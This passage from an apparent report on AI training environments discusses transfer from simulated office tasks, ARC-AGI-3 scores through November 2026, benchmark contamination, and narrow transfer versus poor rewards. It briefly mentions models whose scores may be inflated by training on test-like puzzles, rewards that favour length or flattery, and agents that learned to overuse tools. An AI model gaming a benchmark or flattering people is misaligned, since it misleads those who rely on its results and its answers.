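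Imitation transferred much better. After Qwen3.6-27B, an older and weaker model, learned to copy the successful attempts of Qwen3.8-27B, its pass rate on AutomationBench doubled from 16% to 32%. Its score on MCP-Mark, a second test with unfamiliar software, rose from 42.5% to 68.5%. So practice in simulated offices can help with other tasks, at least when a model has a stronger model to copy.

The choice of environments also made a large difference. Jiang and colleagues trained the older model on 2,229 successful attempts from their own tasks, and did the same with tasks from four other projects. Training on their own tasks gave a pass rate of 29.5%, while the other sets gave between 15.8% and 21.5%, the lowest of which was no better than the untrained model. The sets differed in several ways, including the length of the attempts, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

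### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a model can cope with games it has never met. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. People can solve every game, most of them within minutes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, gives the score for each completed level as

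$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where h is the number of actions a typical successful person needed and a is the number the model used. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. The score has an upper limit, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that finishes only the first, as efficiently as a person, earns 6.7%.

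In March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, which means that it finished almost nothing. Scores then rose very quickly:

| Date | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figures come from ARC Prize, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In the adapted set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

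Part of the early failure came from how the models were tested, more than from difficulty learning new games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games when it lost its reasoning after every move, and 38.3% when it could keep that reasoning and condense its history. The grid was also an obstacle. *DiG-bench* (2026) recast the logic of five of the public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, cleared every level of all five. The text versions could not match the originals exactly, because some of the puzzles depend on spatial layout, but the result suggests that the model could work out unfamiliar rules when it did not also have to interpret a picture.

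A company could also raise its score by training on similar games. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. It noticed that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned that numbering. With enough generated puzzles, a model could have practised something close to almost any test item, just as training on 10,000 levels in Procgen was enough to make new levels familiar.

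Copying solutions to the public games can't explain Astra's result. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have seen the 25 public games in training, because both models came out after the games. But the official scores come from 55 other games, which the foundation keeps private and deliberately made unlike the public ones. Practice on thousands of invented games in the same format could still have helped Astra.

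Published evidence doesn't show how much training in environments contributed to this result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is too general to answer the question. The result does show that a model can now learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from very little play. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation, but notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

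### Narrow transfer or poor rewards?

AI systems have proved famous theorems, yet expert reviewers have rejected their research papers. One explanation is that reinforcement learning improves the tasks a model practises and their close relatives, but little else. *ARC-AGI-3* supports this view, arguing that current models can automate a field only if they have enough knowledge of it and the field offers exact feedback. The paper concludes that they "remain bound to task-specific training". Another explanation is that skills transfer widely, but in fields without exact checks the training also rewards the wrong things, such as length or flattery.

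The two explanations are connected, because if skill at mathematics carried over fully to research papers, developers could train on mathematics alone and would not need a good reward for papers. A poor reward does harm only when the model still needs to learn something that did not transfer, or when training on that reward worsens a skill the model already had.

A test of narrow transfer needs a task that has an exact check but was missing from training. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have definite wins, and the models almost never won. This is weaker evidence than it seemed in March, because the set-up and the grid explain some of the failure. The office tasks are better evidence, because the training and the test were similar in kind, yet higher reward in training brought little improvement on the test.

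In Cohere's checklist experiment, practice with a model's judgement as the reward produced about three-quarters of the improvement that practice with an exact check did. So for simple instructions, practising at all mattered more than having an exact reward. That could be different for research papers, where a judge can be wrong about much more than a word limit.

For the small and medium-sized models in these experiments, narrow transfer seems to explain more of the unevenness. The gains were largest on problems close to the training tasks and shrank or disappeared on less similar ones, even where a program could check the answers. Frontier models are harder to judge because their developers do not publish the list of tasks they trained on, so outsiders can't tell which successes required any transfer.

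Habits can also carry over to tasks where they do harm. Every task in the *LegoEnv* training set required the agent to change at least one record. After imitating successful attempts at these tasks, the two weaker models became 5 to 8 points worse at recognising requests for which they should not use a tool.
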